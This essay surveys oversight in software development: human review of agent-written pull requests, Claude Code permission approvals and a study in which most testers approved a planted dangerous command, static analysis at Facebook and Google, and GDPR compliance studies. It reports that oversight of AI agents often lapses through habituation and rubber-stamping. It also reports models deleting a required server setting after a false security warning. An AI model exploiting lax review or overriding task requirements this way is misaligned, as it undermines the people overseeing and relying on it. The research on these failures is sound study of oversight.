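Nobody has a good count of how often approval is a formality. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,574 pull requests written by people in popular GitHub projects. In 69 percent of them, no human visibly took part in the review. The share that went without human scrutiny could be lower, since reviewers may have read some changes closely and approved them without comment. It could also be higher, since the study counted remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as participation.

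### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

Duma and colleagues also examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents and found no recorded review for 61 percent of them. Another 23 percent had only other AI tools as reviewers, and humans had visibly taken part in reviewing the remaining 16 percent.

When Duma and colleagues compared agents and humans within the same projects, humans took part in reviewing 30 percent of the agents' changes and 31 percent of the human ones. The low overall figure therefore seems to come mostly from the kinds of projects in which agents submit changes, rather than from people accepting AI-written code without review.

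About a quarter of human comments on code changes written by AI agents were commands to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2 percent of comments on changes written by people. Somebody who tells an agent to fix a failed check is taking part in the review but may not have read the code.

Reviewers report being stricter with AI-written changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Sixty-five percent said they initially trust AI-written changes less than human-written ones. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44 percent said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19 percent for a human-written one.

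Experiments show less sign of this strictness. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels for the author's job title and use of AI. The job title biased their ratings, but the AI label didn't.

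On live projects, reviewers spend more effort on AI-written code by some measures. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The reviewers may have been stricter, or the code may have needed more fixing.

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security-related changes drew more than twice as many review comments as their other changes, and that projects accepted a smaller share of the security-related changes. Reviewers seem to look harder when a change is plainly about security, although such changes may also be more difficult. But a flaw like the log leak can be in a change about something else, such as a registration form.

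Reviewers may also relax as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes on GitHub during seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 28 percent in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42 percent in the latest tenth, and comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over this period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

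Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected just as closely. But the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely someone reads, because reviewers have less to say about better code. The agents all received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. They acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if it did.

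### Approving an agent's commands

Programmers who use an agent on their own computer face smaller decisions far more often. In its manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks for permission to run commands, which can mean dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone can't show whether people are paying attention.

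In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so people guarding their own projects might be more careful. The decline within sessions may partly reflect which testers got furthest, since those who click through requests without reading reach the fiftieth sooner. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of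 the same commands. But these biases would have to be very large for a measured rate of 13.6 percent to be consistent with effective oversight.

Many users have stopped reviewing commands altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission requests.

Users are much more critical when Claude Code presents a plan of its intended work for approval. They reject 39 percent of these plans. Many of the rejections probably concern what the user wants built rather than safety, but users have to read a plan to object to it.

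## Static analysis warnings at Facebook and Google

A static analysis tool runs the same checks on every change, whereas a human reviewer can forget to check for security problems. But the tool is useless if engineers ignore what it finds. Facebook, now Meta, had this problem with Infer, which it acquired in 2013 by buying the start-up behind the tool. Infer looks for faults, including ones that can crash an app, and can trace them through long chains of code. Its explanation of one fault in the encryption library OpenSSL had 61 steps.

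### The nightly list and the review comment

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how Facebook's engineers introduced Infer. At first, they ran it every night on all of the Android app's code. They went through the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 faults to the developers they thought best able to fix them. The engineers believed that fewer than 20 percent of the reports were false alarms, but the developers acted on almost none of the faults they were assigned.

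The team then had Infer run whenever an engineer submitted a change for review. It usually finished within 15 to 20 minutes and posted its findings in the review tool alongside human reviewers' comments. The fix rate, the share of reported problems that engineers resolve, rose to more than 70 percent, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms stayed the same.

This surprised the Infer team but not Facebook's developers, who gave two explanations. One was the effort of switching context. An engineer who receives a report about other code has to put the current task aside and work out what that code does. During review, the engineer is already thinking about the code that the report covers.

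The developers' other explanation was that a comment on a new change goes to somebody who probably just caused the problem. The right person to fix an old fault can be hard to find, because whoever wrote the code may have moved to other work or left the company.

### How much of the difference was timing?

This wasn't a randomised trial, and Facebook changed several things at once. In its usual review mode, Infer reports only faults that the code change under review introduces. It matches faults by type and error message, not line number, so moving an old fault doesn't make it count as new. The nightly list covered existing code, where many faults had presumably been present for months without causing visible trouble.

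The list of faults was short, but chance can't explain the result. Even if developers had fixed 2 of 25, the margin of error would extend only to about 26 percent, far below 70 percent.

The age of the faults is a better alternative explanation. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes a survey in which developers who had just run into certain errors while compiling new code considered 74 percent of them real problems, compared with 21 percent among developers who had received corrections for the same kinds of errors in existing code. Google's engineers call this a "survivor effect", because testing and review have usually caught the serious faults by the time code has been in use for a while.

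If fix rates fell in the same proportion, a 70 percent rate for new faults would imply about 20 percent for old ones. This calculation is rough because it combines two companies and different tools, but it suggests that the age of the faults explains much, though probably not all, of the gap at Facebook.

Review also adds social pressure. The reviewer can see whether the author has ignored a warning, and reviewers at Google typically withhold approval until the author has dealt with every comment, including the automatic ones.

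I think it's still true that engineers fix far more faults when told about new ones during review than when given a list of old ones. We still don't know how much of the difference is due to timing alone. A company could find out by reporting a random half of new faults during review and the rest the next morning.

### Three failed attempts at Google

Google had earlier tried similar arrangements with FindBugs, a tool for Java code, but none lasted. From 2006, FindBugs ran every night and posted its findings to a dashboard that few engineers visited.

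Next, a small team picked out the most important findings and filed bug reports by hand. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers took part in a "Fixit" week devoted to these warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of them and filed bug reports for 44 percent, but fixed only 640, or 16 percent. The engineers had set time aside for this work, so switching context should have been much less of an obstacle than usual. Apparently, many old faults aren't worth fixing even to people who have the time. The 16 percent is close to the rough estimate of 20 percent for old faults.

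The third attempt put FindBugs warnings into code review, where Infer later succeeded. It failed too, which shows that putting warnings into code review isn't enough if the warnings are poor. Developers stopped trusting the tool because of its false alarms. Each developer could also filter the warnings, so two people looking at the same change might see different ones. Google dropped the arrangement in 2011, when it replaced its review tool.

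Google eventually got engineers to accept corrections to old code by doing the work for them. The team behind Error Prone, a set of extra checks for the Java compiler, generated the corrections automatically and sent each team a small change to approve. The teams eventually approved all of them. Of the surveyed developers who had received one of these changes, 57 percent were happy about it, 41 percent were neutral and 2 percent complained. Once the old instances of a faulty pattern were gone, Google made the pattern a compiler error so that nobody could add a new one.

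### Tricorder and the "Not useful" button

Google's next system, Tricorder, also shows warnings during review, but its team tries hard to keep bad ones out. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, in *Tricorder* (2015), describe how. By default, most checks produce warnings only on lines that the engineer has changed. Reviewers can click "Please fix" on a warning, authors can apply a suggested correction, and either can click "Not useful". For each check, the team calculates

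not-useful rate = N / (N + P + A)

where N is the number of "Not useful" clicks, P the number of "Please fix" clicks and A the number of corrections applied. A check with 12, 60 and 28 of these has a rate of 12 percent. At 10 percent or more, the check goes on probation and its author has to show progress. Above 25 percent, the team may switch it off immediately. By 2018, the team was disabling checks above 10 percent until their authors improved them.

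Across all of Tricorder, users clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times each day in early 2018, applied about 3,000 corrections and clicked "Not useful" 250 times, which gives a not-useful rate of about 3 percent. The rate leaves out warnings that engineers silently ignored, so it doesn't mean that they fixed the other 97 percent. In the earlier data, Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings a day, of which 716 received a "Please fix" click and 48 a "Not useful" click. Most of the findings were on unchanged lines, so they were hidden, and Google could not measure how many of the rest anybody read. The rate is best understood as a measure of annoyance, which is roughly how Sadowski and colleagues describe it.

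Google counts any report that a developer chooses not to act on as an "effective false positive", even if the report is correct. This definition is stricter than the team's formula for false alarms, and it makes the author of a check responsible for persuading developers to act on its reports. For example, one check warned about too many arguments in a call to a text-formatting function. About once a week, somebody complained that the check was wrong. It was right every time, but the developers didn't know that the function accepts only one kind of placeholder. The team added this fact to the message, and the complaints stopped.

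Sadowski and colleagues also counted how often one unnecessary piece of C++ code appeared at Google. The number fell sharply after Tricorder began showing a warning about it. Developers stopped writing it in new code and removed old instances elsewhere. There was no comparison group, but several other patterns also became rarer, or at least stopped spreading, after Google enabled checks for them.

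### How false alarms lose engineers' attention

If an engineer needs ten minutes to investigate each warning, finding a real fault takes about 11 minutes on average when one warning in ten is false, and 100 minutes when nine in ten are. At 100 minutes, an engineer with a deadline may sensibly stop reading the warnings, and will then miss the real faults too.

Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers, all of whom thought the tools were beneficial. Fourteen complained about the output, including the number of false alarms and the volume of warnings. One remembered a long list from FindBugs as "a bunch of junk to sift through". Nineteen had trouble understanding the warnings, such as why something was a problem or what to do instead. Developers also commonly complained about having to leave their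 programming environment to run a tool or read its results, and one said, "If it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it."

Sixteen of the 20 developers interviewed worked at the same large company, and all 20 had already used static analysis tools, so the interviews can't explain why other developers never try them. Their complaints fit Google's experience with FindBugs, and suggest that accuracy alone wouldn't be enough, because an engineer who doesn't understand a correct warning may treat it like a false one.

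A company can reduce false alarms by suppressing doubtful warnings, but it will usually miss more real faults. How many it should suppress depends on how serious the faults are. At Facebook, engineers fixed only about half of Infer's reports of concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. They still wanted the reports because these errors are hard to track down by other means.

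### A separate route for security faults

Facebook tolerates more false alarms for security and privacy faults, and sends many of these warnings to specialists. Its tool Zoncolan checks more than 100 million lines of code, including the Facebook website's, for places where data from an outsider can reach a sensitive operation. In one example, an attacker could have manipulated a form for adding someone to a group so that submitting it deleted the user's account.

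Facebook sorts these warnings by how reliable they are. Zoncolan posts the most reliable kinds on the code change, with an explanation and references to past incidents. Less certain ones go to the security engineer on call, who can block the change and help its author rewrite it. The rest go on a master list that security engineers search when they review a project.

People acted on close to 80 percent of Zoncolan's reports. This figure isn't directly comparable to Infer's 70 percent, because an "action" on the master list can just mean that a security engineer asked a product team for a fix.

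Over six months, Zoncolan led to action on 211 severe faults during review and 122 in existing code. The master list resembles the nightly list that the Android developers ignored, except that its readers are specialists whose job includes looking for old faults. Such a list can evidently work if someone has the time and the duty to read it.

Facebook attributes 43.3 percent of the severe security bugs it detected to Zoncolan, more than to manual security reviews or reports from outsiders. It also knew of about 11 faults that Zoncolan should have caught but didn't, and the number still undiscovered is unknown.

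### Does obeying the rules prevent faults?

Fixing a warning protects users only if the warning is related to a real fault. Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen tested that relationship for MISRA C, a set of rules for writing safer C programs. British car companies published the first version in 1998, and many other industries adopted it.

*Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2008) examined driver software for a small device that receives television on a phone. The developers at the chip company NXP hadn't used a coding standard, so the rule violations were still in the code. The researchers followed each violation through 214 versions and checked whether someone later changed or deleted the line containing it to fix a fault. About 17 percent of all lines were part of such a fix, so a tool that picked lines at random would be right about 17 percent of the time.

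Of the 72 rules that the code violated, only nine were better than random picking, by the researchers' test, at locating lines that were later fixed, and 29 never matched a fix. The evidence for four of the nine is weak, because each had only two violations, one of them on a line later changed in a fix. Two lines picked at random would include at least one such line about 31 percent of the time. The evidence for one rule was much better, with 258 violations, 26 percent of them on lines later changed in a fix.

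Enforcing useless rules can do harm, because every edit might introduce a new fault. Boogerd and Moonen cite an older study by Adams in which 15 percent of corrections introduced one. At that rate, if engineers edit 100 violations of a rule and five are real faults, they remove five faults and add 15. By this standard, 61 of the 72 rules weren't worth enforcing, and full compliance might have made the software less reliable. Many edits to satisfy a coding rule are simpler than the corrections Adams studied, though, so 15 percent may be too high. The method also misses some benefits. It counts a violation as a false alarm if nobody had found the fault by the end of the project, and it can't measure whether following a rule from the start would have prevented mistakes.

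The second study, *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (2009), used a larger and more mature television component from the same company. Of 88 rules, 10 predicted where faults were, and only two of those were among the nine from the first project. (The paper mentions one, but the published results of the two studies share two.) One rule accounted for most of the violations, about 183,000, and only 755 of these were on lines that someone changed to fix a fault.

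Since the useful rules differed so much between two projects at one company, a standard list will probably include many that don't help a given project. Boogerd and Moonen suggest starting with a few rules that suit the project and adding others that turn out to predict faults. Google retires checks in a similar way, but relies on engineers' opinions of the warnings, whereas Boogerd and Moonen used recorded faults.

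### When AI finds or repairs the fault

AI tools now write review comments too, and engineers seem to respond to many of them. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the company Beko in which 73.8 percent of automated comments were marked "resolved". An engineer can mark a comment as resolved without repairing anything, so this figure is not equivalent to Infer's fix rate at Facebook, which counted only warnings that disappeared because an engineer changed the code.

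Some faults that AI finds also get fixed quickly. In 2026, Google took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix Chrome faults reported by outsiders, and 16 to 26 days when the report credited an AI system with finding the fault, according to *SoK* (2026). The AI-found faults may have been more serious or easier to fix. Most faults that people report to software makers in bulk remain unfixed.

Warnings shown during code review may be becoming less effective. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured human comments per thousand lines of code under review. By June 2026, the figure had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46 percent for other changes. If reviewers are reading less closely, code authors can ignore automatic warnings more easily.

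AI can also do the repairs, which would remove the main obstacle to clearing lists of old faults. The agent in *CodeCureAgent* (2025) produced plausible fixes for 968 of 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects. An older automatic tool could process only 62 of those warnings. However, a project's developers might not accept a plausible fix, and somebody still has to review it.

Engineers tend to ignore false alarms, which leaves the code unchanged, but an AI model may act on them and remove something the task requires. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) gave three models warnings while they were writing code. In one set of tasks, the specification required a server to accept connections from outside, and a security check flagged the setting that allowed this. The models had instructions to follow a warning only if it didn't conflict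 with the task, but they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. All three were open-weight models, two of them from an older generation, so the best current models may handle such conflicts better.

The warnings did help in some cases. On a set of tasks chosen to suit static analysis, one method of passing them to the most capable of the three models raised the share of programs that worked and were secure from 52.5 to 64.4 percent. But a clean result from the analyser was a poor guide to security. Lunghi and colleagues compared four methods of using warnings across the three models on those tasks. In all 12 comparisons, significantly more programs worked and had no warnings left, but a separate assessment of the code found a significant improvement in security in only two.

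## Data protection law in programmers' hands

A data protection law states principles, and somebody has to work out which code they affect, whereas a static analysis warning points to a line of code. The best-studied example of such a law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It applies to companies anywhere that handle the personal data of people in the EU. Personal data includes even the identifying numbers that websites store in a visitor's browser. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its yearly global revenue, whichever is higher.

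### What the law asks of a system's builders

Much of the GDPR concerns records and notices, but four of its demands directly affect what software does. Under purpose limitation, a company that collected email addresses to confirm medical appointments can't simply start using them for advertising. Under data minimisation, it may collect and use only the data that its purpose requires. If it relies on a user's consent, that consent must be free, informed and given through a clear action. Users can also ask the company to delete their data. Another article requires companies to build data protection into a system from the start, which engineers call privacy by design.

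These principles are hard to turn into code partly because the law doesn't mention particular technologies. Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021), in *Before and after GDPR*, add that the law places no direct obligations on software developers. The duties fall on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. App developers also include ready-made tracking code from other companies, which they usually can't inspect or change.

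In *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that*, Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues (2024) showed typical privacy requirements to ten developers, ten privacy experts and ten team coordinators, such as product owners. One requirement was to put "access control" on a database table. Thirteen of the 20 developers and coordinators said this was too vague to build. They needed to know, for example, which users should have access and whether it should cover the whole table or only part of it.

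Many participants also confused privacy with security. Eight of the ten coordinators and five of the ten developers brought up measures such as encryption when the researchers asked about privacy. Encrypting a list of email addresses protects it from thieves, but it doesn't stop the company from sending adverts to everyone on it.

### Three tasks in a health app

In the fullest experiment on the subject, Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Sorry for bugging you so much*, paid 30 professional developers in Germany €315 each to work in a laboratory for up to five hours. The developers worked on an app through which patients book doctors' appointments and share their health records. After a warm-up, they had to repair the app's backup function, which raised no privacy issue, and then do three tasks that did:

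- delete the account of a user who had asked for this;
- finish a search function that lets doctors look up past treatments for a disease;
- build a function for emailing adverts to all users.

The researchers randomly assigned the developers to three groups of ten. The first group's instructions didn't mention privacy. The second group's instructions asked, at the beginning and again at the end, for a solution that complied with privacy rules. The third group got the same request and could also chat with a certified data protection officer.

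| Group | Fully compliant | Partly compliant | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of privacy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Asked for privacy | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Asked, with an expert on chat | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| All 90 submissions | 11 | 6 | 17 |

Horstmann and colleagues report that 79 of the 90 submissions failed to comply, which leaves 11 full solutions. They also report 17 compliant "attempts" (3, 6 and 8 in the three groups), but that total includes six partial solutions, which are counted among the 79 failures.

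Some of the 79 failures were unfinished work, but compliance was also low among the submissions that worked. The developers got only 58 of the 90 submissions working, and at most nine of those 58 complied, or 16 percent. The other two of the 11 compliant submissions were advert functions that checked for consent but couldn't yet send the emails.

Asking developers to comply with privacy regulations helped much less than asking for secure password storage had in the Bonn experiments. Full compliance rose from one submission in 30 to three, while the password request raised success among freelancers by more than 40 percentage points. A developer asked to store a password securely can search for the standard method and copy it, but complying with privacy regulations first requires noticing that the backup or the mailing list is a problem.

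The expert group did best, but the groups were very small. Five of the ten developers in the expert group produced at least one fully compliant submission, compared with one of the ten in the first group. If the difference in treatment had no effect, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in seven. Horstmann and colleagues describe the study as qualitative and don't claim that the results generalise.

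The search function had the most compliant solutions, six of 30. Five of those six developers reused the app's existing permission system, which lets patients allow particular doctors to see their records. The app had no consent system to reuse for adverts. Thirteen developers built a working advert function, and none checked whether users had agreed to receive adverts.

Afterwards, 28 of the 30 developers said that not every doctor should be able to see every patient's data, and 22 mentioned consent for the adverts. The interviewer had just asked them about the privacy issues in each task, so some may have noticed the problems only then, but others clearly noticed while coding. One wondered whether users had signed up for a newsletter, found no such feature, and built the function anyway, reasoning "okay, you want it, and then you get it". Ten developers said the problem was in code somebody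 else had written, so it wasn't their job to fix it.

### Deleting one patient

Suppose a patient asks the company to delete her account. The database stores her name, appointments and medical conditions in separate tables, linked by her patient number. An engineer deletes her rows from every table, and she disappears from the app, but last night's backup still contains them. If the server fails next week and the company restores that backup, her records return, possibly without anyone noticing. One coordinator in the 2024 interviews described the same problem with a deleted form that "can be brought back into life".

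To comply, the developers in the experiment had to delete or anonymise the user's data in the backups too. They all knew the backups existed, because the researchers had deliberately put the repair task first. Twenty-five developers removed the user from the live database, but only three also removed all of the user's data from the backups. One of the three had only the privacy request, and the other two also had the expert.

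Three other developers dealt with only part of the user's data. One cleaned some tables in the backup but not the rest, and one cleaned a single backup but left the user's data in others. The third anonymised the main patient table but left the patient's number elsewhere. Another developer deleted all of the app's backups, which removed the user's data but meant that a server failure could have destroyed everybody else's records.

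Ten developers said in the interviews that the data in the backup also had to be deleted, but by the researchers' count only two had acted on this. Two developers thought the user's data was too important to delete at all. Only two recognised the task as a deletion request under the GDPR.

### Why so few asked the expert

Only four of the ten developers who could chat with the expert did so, and those four produced five of the group's seven compliant submissions. These figures may overstate how much the expert helped, because developers who care about privacy are probably more likely to ask, and some would have complied anyway. One asked whether to delete the patient's data from the backups too, and later called the answer "kind of obvious". Another only told the expert that they had cleaned the backups.

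The developers mostly used the chat to confirm solutions they had already thought of. The one who used it most apologised for "bugging" the expert. Two who never used it were afraid of asking too much or didn't know what to ask, and others said they didn't need help. One claimed to have missed both the privacy request and the chat, but the screen recording showed them reading the request and using the chat window.

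Several developers, across all three groups, said they would contact an expert or a legal team in their real jobs. At least two of them had an expert available during the study but didn't ask. Many developers searched the web for help with technical problems, but only four of the 30 looked up anything about privacy. One of the four read an official text about health data and found it "very much legalese".

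Horstmann and colleagues didn't test having an expert examine every submission, as a code reviewer would. That would take more of the expert's time, but it wouldn't depend on developers realising that they have a question and being willing to ask it.

### Looking for privacy problems with ChatGPT

An AI assistant doesn't get annoyed by questions, so developers may be more willing to consult one. In *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*, Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 30 software professionals a description of a fitness app and asked them to write down its privacy issues and possible remedies. The participants spent ten minutes using only their own knowledge, then ten minutes with the web and ten with ChatGPT, in random order. A lawyer had helped the researchers identify the issues in the description.

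Participants added an average of 5.2 issues or remedies from their own knowledge, 1.8 from the web and 9.9 from ChatGPT. The ChatGPT average is misleading because some participants pasted its replies into their notes, which added 74 entries for one of them. The median participant added 5 from their own knowledge and 4.5 from ChatGPT. Participants also used their own knowledge first, which gave it an advantage because nobody had yet written down the obvious points.

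Twenty-three participants wrote down that the app collected a lot of personal data. Only two noted the sharing of location data. Only one noted that the app reused data for adverts and recommendations, which raises the question of purpose limitation, although 21 had mentioned that reuse aloud. As in the health app study, participants recognised more than they acted on. ChatGPT's output included the description's lack of a limit on how long the app would keep data in 24 cases, but only 12 participants' notes included a time limit as a remedy.

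The web searches mostly led to blog posts by companies, privacy organisations and news outlets. Seventeen participants read other companies' privacy policies, and only seven visited government sites. One participant found an academic paper that recommended blockchains for fitness apps, asked ChatGPT to summarise it, and got back a recommendation to use a blockchain.

Horstmann and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT tended to give generic advice and rarely identified problems specific to the app unless participants steered it towards them. Participants used ChatGPT-4, which is several generations old, and current models would probably find more problems. They could also inspect the code, which would help with a problem like the forgotten backup. But finding more problems would help only if developers acted on them.

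### Engineers and lawyers

Earlier interviews help explain why developers neglect privacy problems, including ones they recognise. In *Why are Developers Struggling to Put GDPR into Practice*, Alhazmi and Arachchilage (2020) found that most of the developers they studied weren't familiar with the law's principles and didn't know how to apply them. Their follow-up, *I'm all Ears!* (2021), found that developers also lacked tools and reference material, and that what they did depended on each client's specifications and budget. *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (2024) reports that the requirements confused open-source developers too, and that few of them consulted legal experts.

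Not knowing the terminology is a less serious problem. In the 2024 interviews, Horstmann and colleagues asked about concepts such as privacy by design and data minimisation. Five of the ten developers didn't recognise all of them by name but had used them at work. Three others were unaware of most of them.

Many engineers also see privacy as somebody else's responsibility. Horstmann and colleagues cite interviews by Bednar and colleagues with six senior engineers, who considered privacy a matter for lawyers and found dealing with the lawyers frustrating. Six of the ten privacy experts in the 2024 study said that developers saw them as a nuisance, and one remarked, "You're always seen as the blocker".

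The two groups seldom talk to each other. Nineteen of the 20 developers and privacy experts said their contact often went through a manager or another intermediary. Most commonly, an expert wrote the requirements, a coordinator passed them on, and the developers had to interpret them on their own. Outside experts had often been hired only to write the requirements and weren't available for questions. *Visualizing Privacy-Relevant Data Flows in Android Applications* (2025), which draws on interviews with 16 data protection officers and legal experts, reports a complaint that developers and lawyers live in "two completely different worlds".

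Often nobody checks the result either. Eight of the ten privacy experts relied on other employees to tell them whether the developers had met the requirements, and five said they lacked the technical skill to check this themselves. "It's normally just sent out and then that's it," one expert said. A developer who had worked for large organisations had never seen one formally assess a finished product against its earlier privacy requirements. By contrast, the reviewer at Facebook can see when an engineer ignores an Infer warning.

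Communication may be even worse at other companies. Horstmann and colleagues mentioned privacy when recruiting, and 15 of the 31 developers they invited declined, compared with two of the 12 experts. The developers who agreed were probably more interested in privacy than most.

### Did the law change products?

A company might comply with the GDPR even if its developers struggle with it, for instance because a manager tells them to remove an advertising tool. Researchers have therefore compared finished products before and after the law took effect. They mostly count trackers, which are pieces of code from other companies that record what users do, often across many sites or apps.

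For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018 while appearing to be a user in France. They counted each site's connections to outside vendors, which provide services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video. One week after the GDPR took effect, connections had fallen by 15 percent. Three quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, so the law very likely caused it. By the end of the year, the total was back at its old level. Connections to advertising vendors fell by 24 percent at first and were still down 6 percent at the end of the year.

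The law's effect may have persisted despite the rebound. Websites had been adding vendors for years, and without the law they might have had even more by the end of 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg had no suitable comparison group for estimating that growth.

Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 publishers' websites from May 2017 to December 2019 and compared those subject to the GDPR with those that weren't. Tracking increased in both groups, but it increased less on the sites subject to the law, an effect that a simple before-and-after count would have missed. Miller and colleagues estimate that the GDPR reduced the number of trackers by about four per publisher, or 14.8 percent, which implies that these sites would otherwise have had about 27 each.

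The true effect may be larger, because the law also covers foreign websites when they handle EU residents' data. If some websites in the comparison group also removed trackers because of the law, comparing the two groups understates its effect. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Peukert and colleagues in which EU websites cut trackers by 7.9 percent and non-EU websites by 12.5 percent.

The studies' findings differ on which trackers declined. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found the most lasting reduction in advertising, while Miller and colleagues found only a limited effect on advertising trackers and a stronger one on trackers that collect and share personal data. The first study used automated visits and the second used reports from real users' browsers, which may explain some of the difference.

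Phone apps showed no such improvement. Kollnig and colleagues scanned nearly two million Android apps from the UK app store, about half from 2017 and half from early 2020, when the GDPR still applied there. The share of apps containing at least one tracker's web address rose from 88.4 to 91.4 percent. The median app contained addresses belonging to five tracking companies in both years.

This scan is weaker evidence about the law's effect than the website studies because it had no comparison group. Tracking in apps might have grown faster without the law. About a quarter of the 2020 apps hadn't received an update since the GDPR took effect. The scan also couldn't detect whether an app had started asking for consent before activating its trackers. But Kollnig and colleagues cite earlier work in which most apps used trackers and few obtained the consent the law requires.

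### Paperwork and real change

Sceptics argue that the law has mainly produced documents and pop-up notices, which would be an example of what Albiston and colleagues call symbolic compliance. There is good evidence of such compliance. *Tracking in apps' privacy policies* (2021) examined 15,145 policies from mobile apps a year after the GDPR took effect. For 48.5 percent of them, opening the policy's web page sent data to other companies, so users were tracked before they could read the policy and decide whether to agree.

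Consent notices have similar problems. According to research summarised by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, most websites that asked for consent in 2018 made accepting easy and put refusal behind a "More Options" button. Websites also loaded tracking cookies before the user answered. Meanwhile, use of vendors selling privacy compliance tools more than doubled.

Differences between companies may also matter more than differences between laws. Prybylo, Haghighi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams*, found that privacy practices depended mainly on an organisation's culture and that regional regulations had no influence. Small companies often can't afford the compliance tools that large ones build for themselves, and Albiston and colleagues write that these smaller companies ignore the requirements.

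The law changed products as well as paperwork. It reduced trackers by about 15 percent, and the comparison with unaffected publishers makes that hard to dismiss as a coincidence. The experiments with developers also suggest this kind of change. A manager can tell engineers to remove a specific vendor, and anyone can check the result by loading the page. Deleting a patient's data from every backup, however, requires an engineer to notice the problem, and outsiders can't see whether it has been done.

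Stronger enforcement might have produced a larger change. Eight of the ten privacy experts in the 2024 interviews said that fear of fines motivated companies to comply. But fines were rare at first, and 21 of 30 national regulators reported lacking the resources they needed. In December 2020, the French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies, though it did so under a French law that implements separate EU rules on electronic privacy. All the website and app data described here predates those fines. By 2026, total fines under the GDPR had passed €6 billion.

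## App store permission warnings and privacy labels

Data protection regulators rarely see an app's code. Google and Apple receive a copy of every app submitted to their stores and can refuse to publish it, so they have far more power over developers than regulators do. They have used that power to reduce the access that apps ask for and to make developers disclose what data they collect.

Before an Android app can read a user's contacts or switch on the camera, its developer has to request the matching "permission". Many apps request more permissions than they need. Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid (2023) interviewed 19 developers for *Stuck in the Permissions With You*. The developers mostly added permissions for a particular feature and rarely removed any. Some weren't sure what a permission covered, such as whether it gave precise or approximate location, so they requested several to avoid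 crashes. Third-party libraries, ready-made code that developers include in their apps, also added permissions the developers hadn't expected.

### Comparing an app with its competitors

Google can't reliably tell from an app's code whether it needs a permission. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic et al., 2019) describes how Google instead compared each app with similar ones. If almost no other chess app asks for the user's contacts, a chess app that does probably doesn't need them.

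The Play store's categories were too broad to use as peer groups, since "Travel and Local" contains both navigation apps and hotel booking apps. The researchers trained a language model on each app's name, category and description, and on data about which apps users tended to click on together. The model turned each app into a list of 200 numbers, with similar apps getting similar lists. An app's peers were the apps with the closest lists, nearly always between 190 and 200 of them. Gmail was at a distance of 0.41 from the closest other email app, 0.68 from a messenger and 0.85 from a chess app. Google employees rated the similarity of pairs of apps without knowing which method had matched them. This method's pairs averaged 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.51 for a method that used only descriptions.

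From August 2017, Google warned developers if their app requested a permission that fewer than 1 percent of its peers requested. Each app had at most 200 peers, so this meant no more than one of them. In September 2018, Google raised the threshold to 3 percent, or up to five peers. The warning appeared in a report on automatic tests that developers can have Google run before they publish a new version. Google named the permission, gave the number of similar apps that had dropped it, and told developers that users prefer apps with fewer permissions and that requesting unnecessary ones "can affect your app's visibility on Google Play". Developers could keep the permission, but they would see the warning again with the next version.

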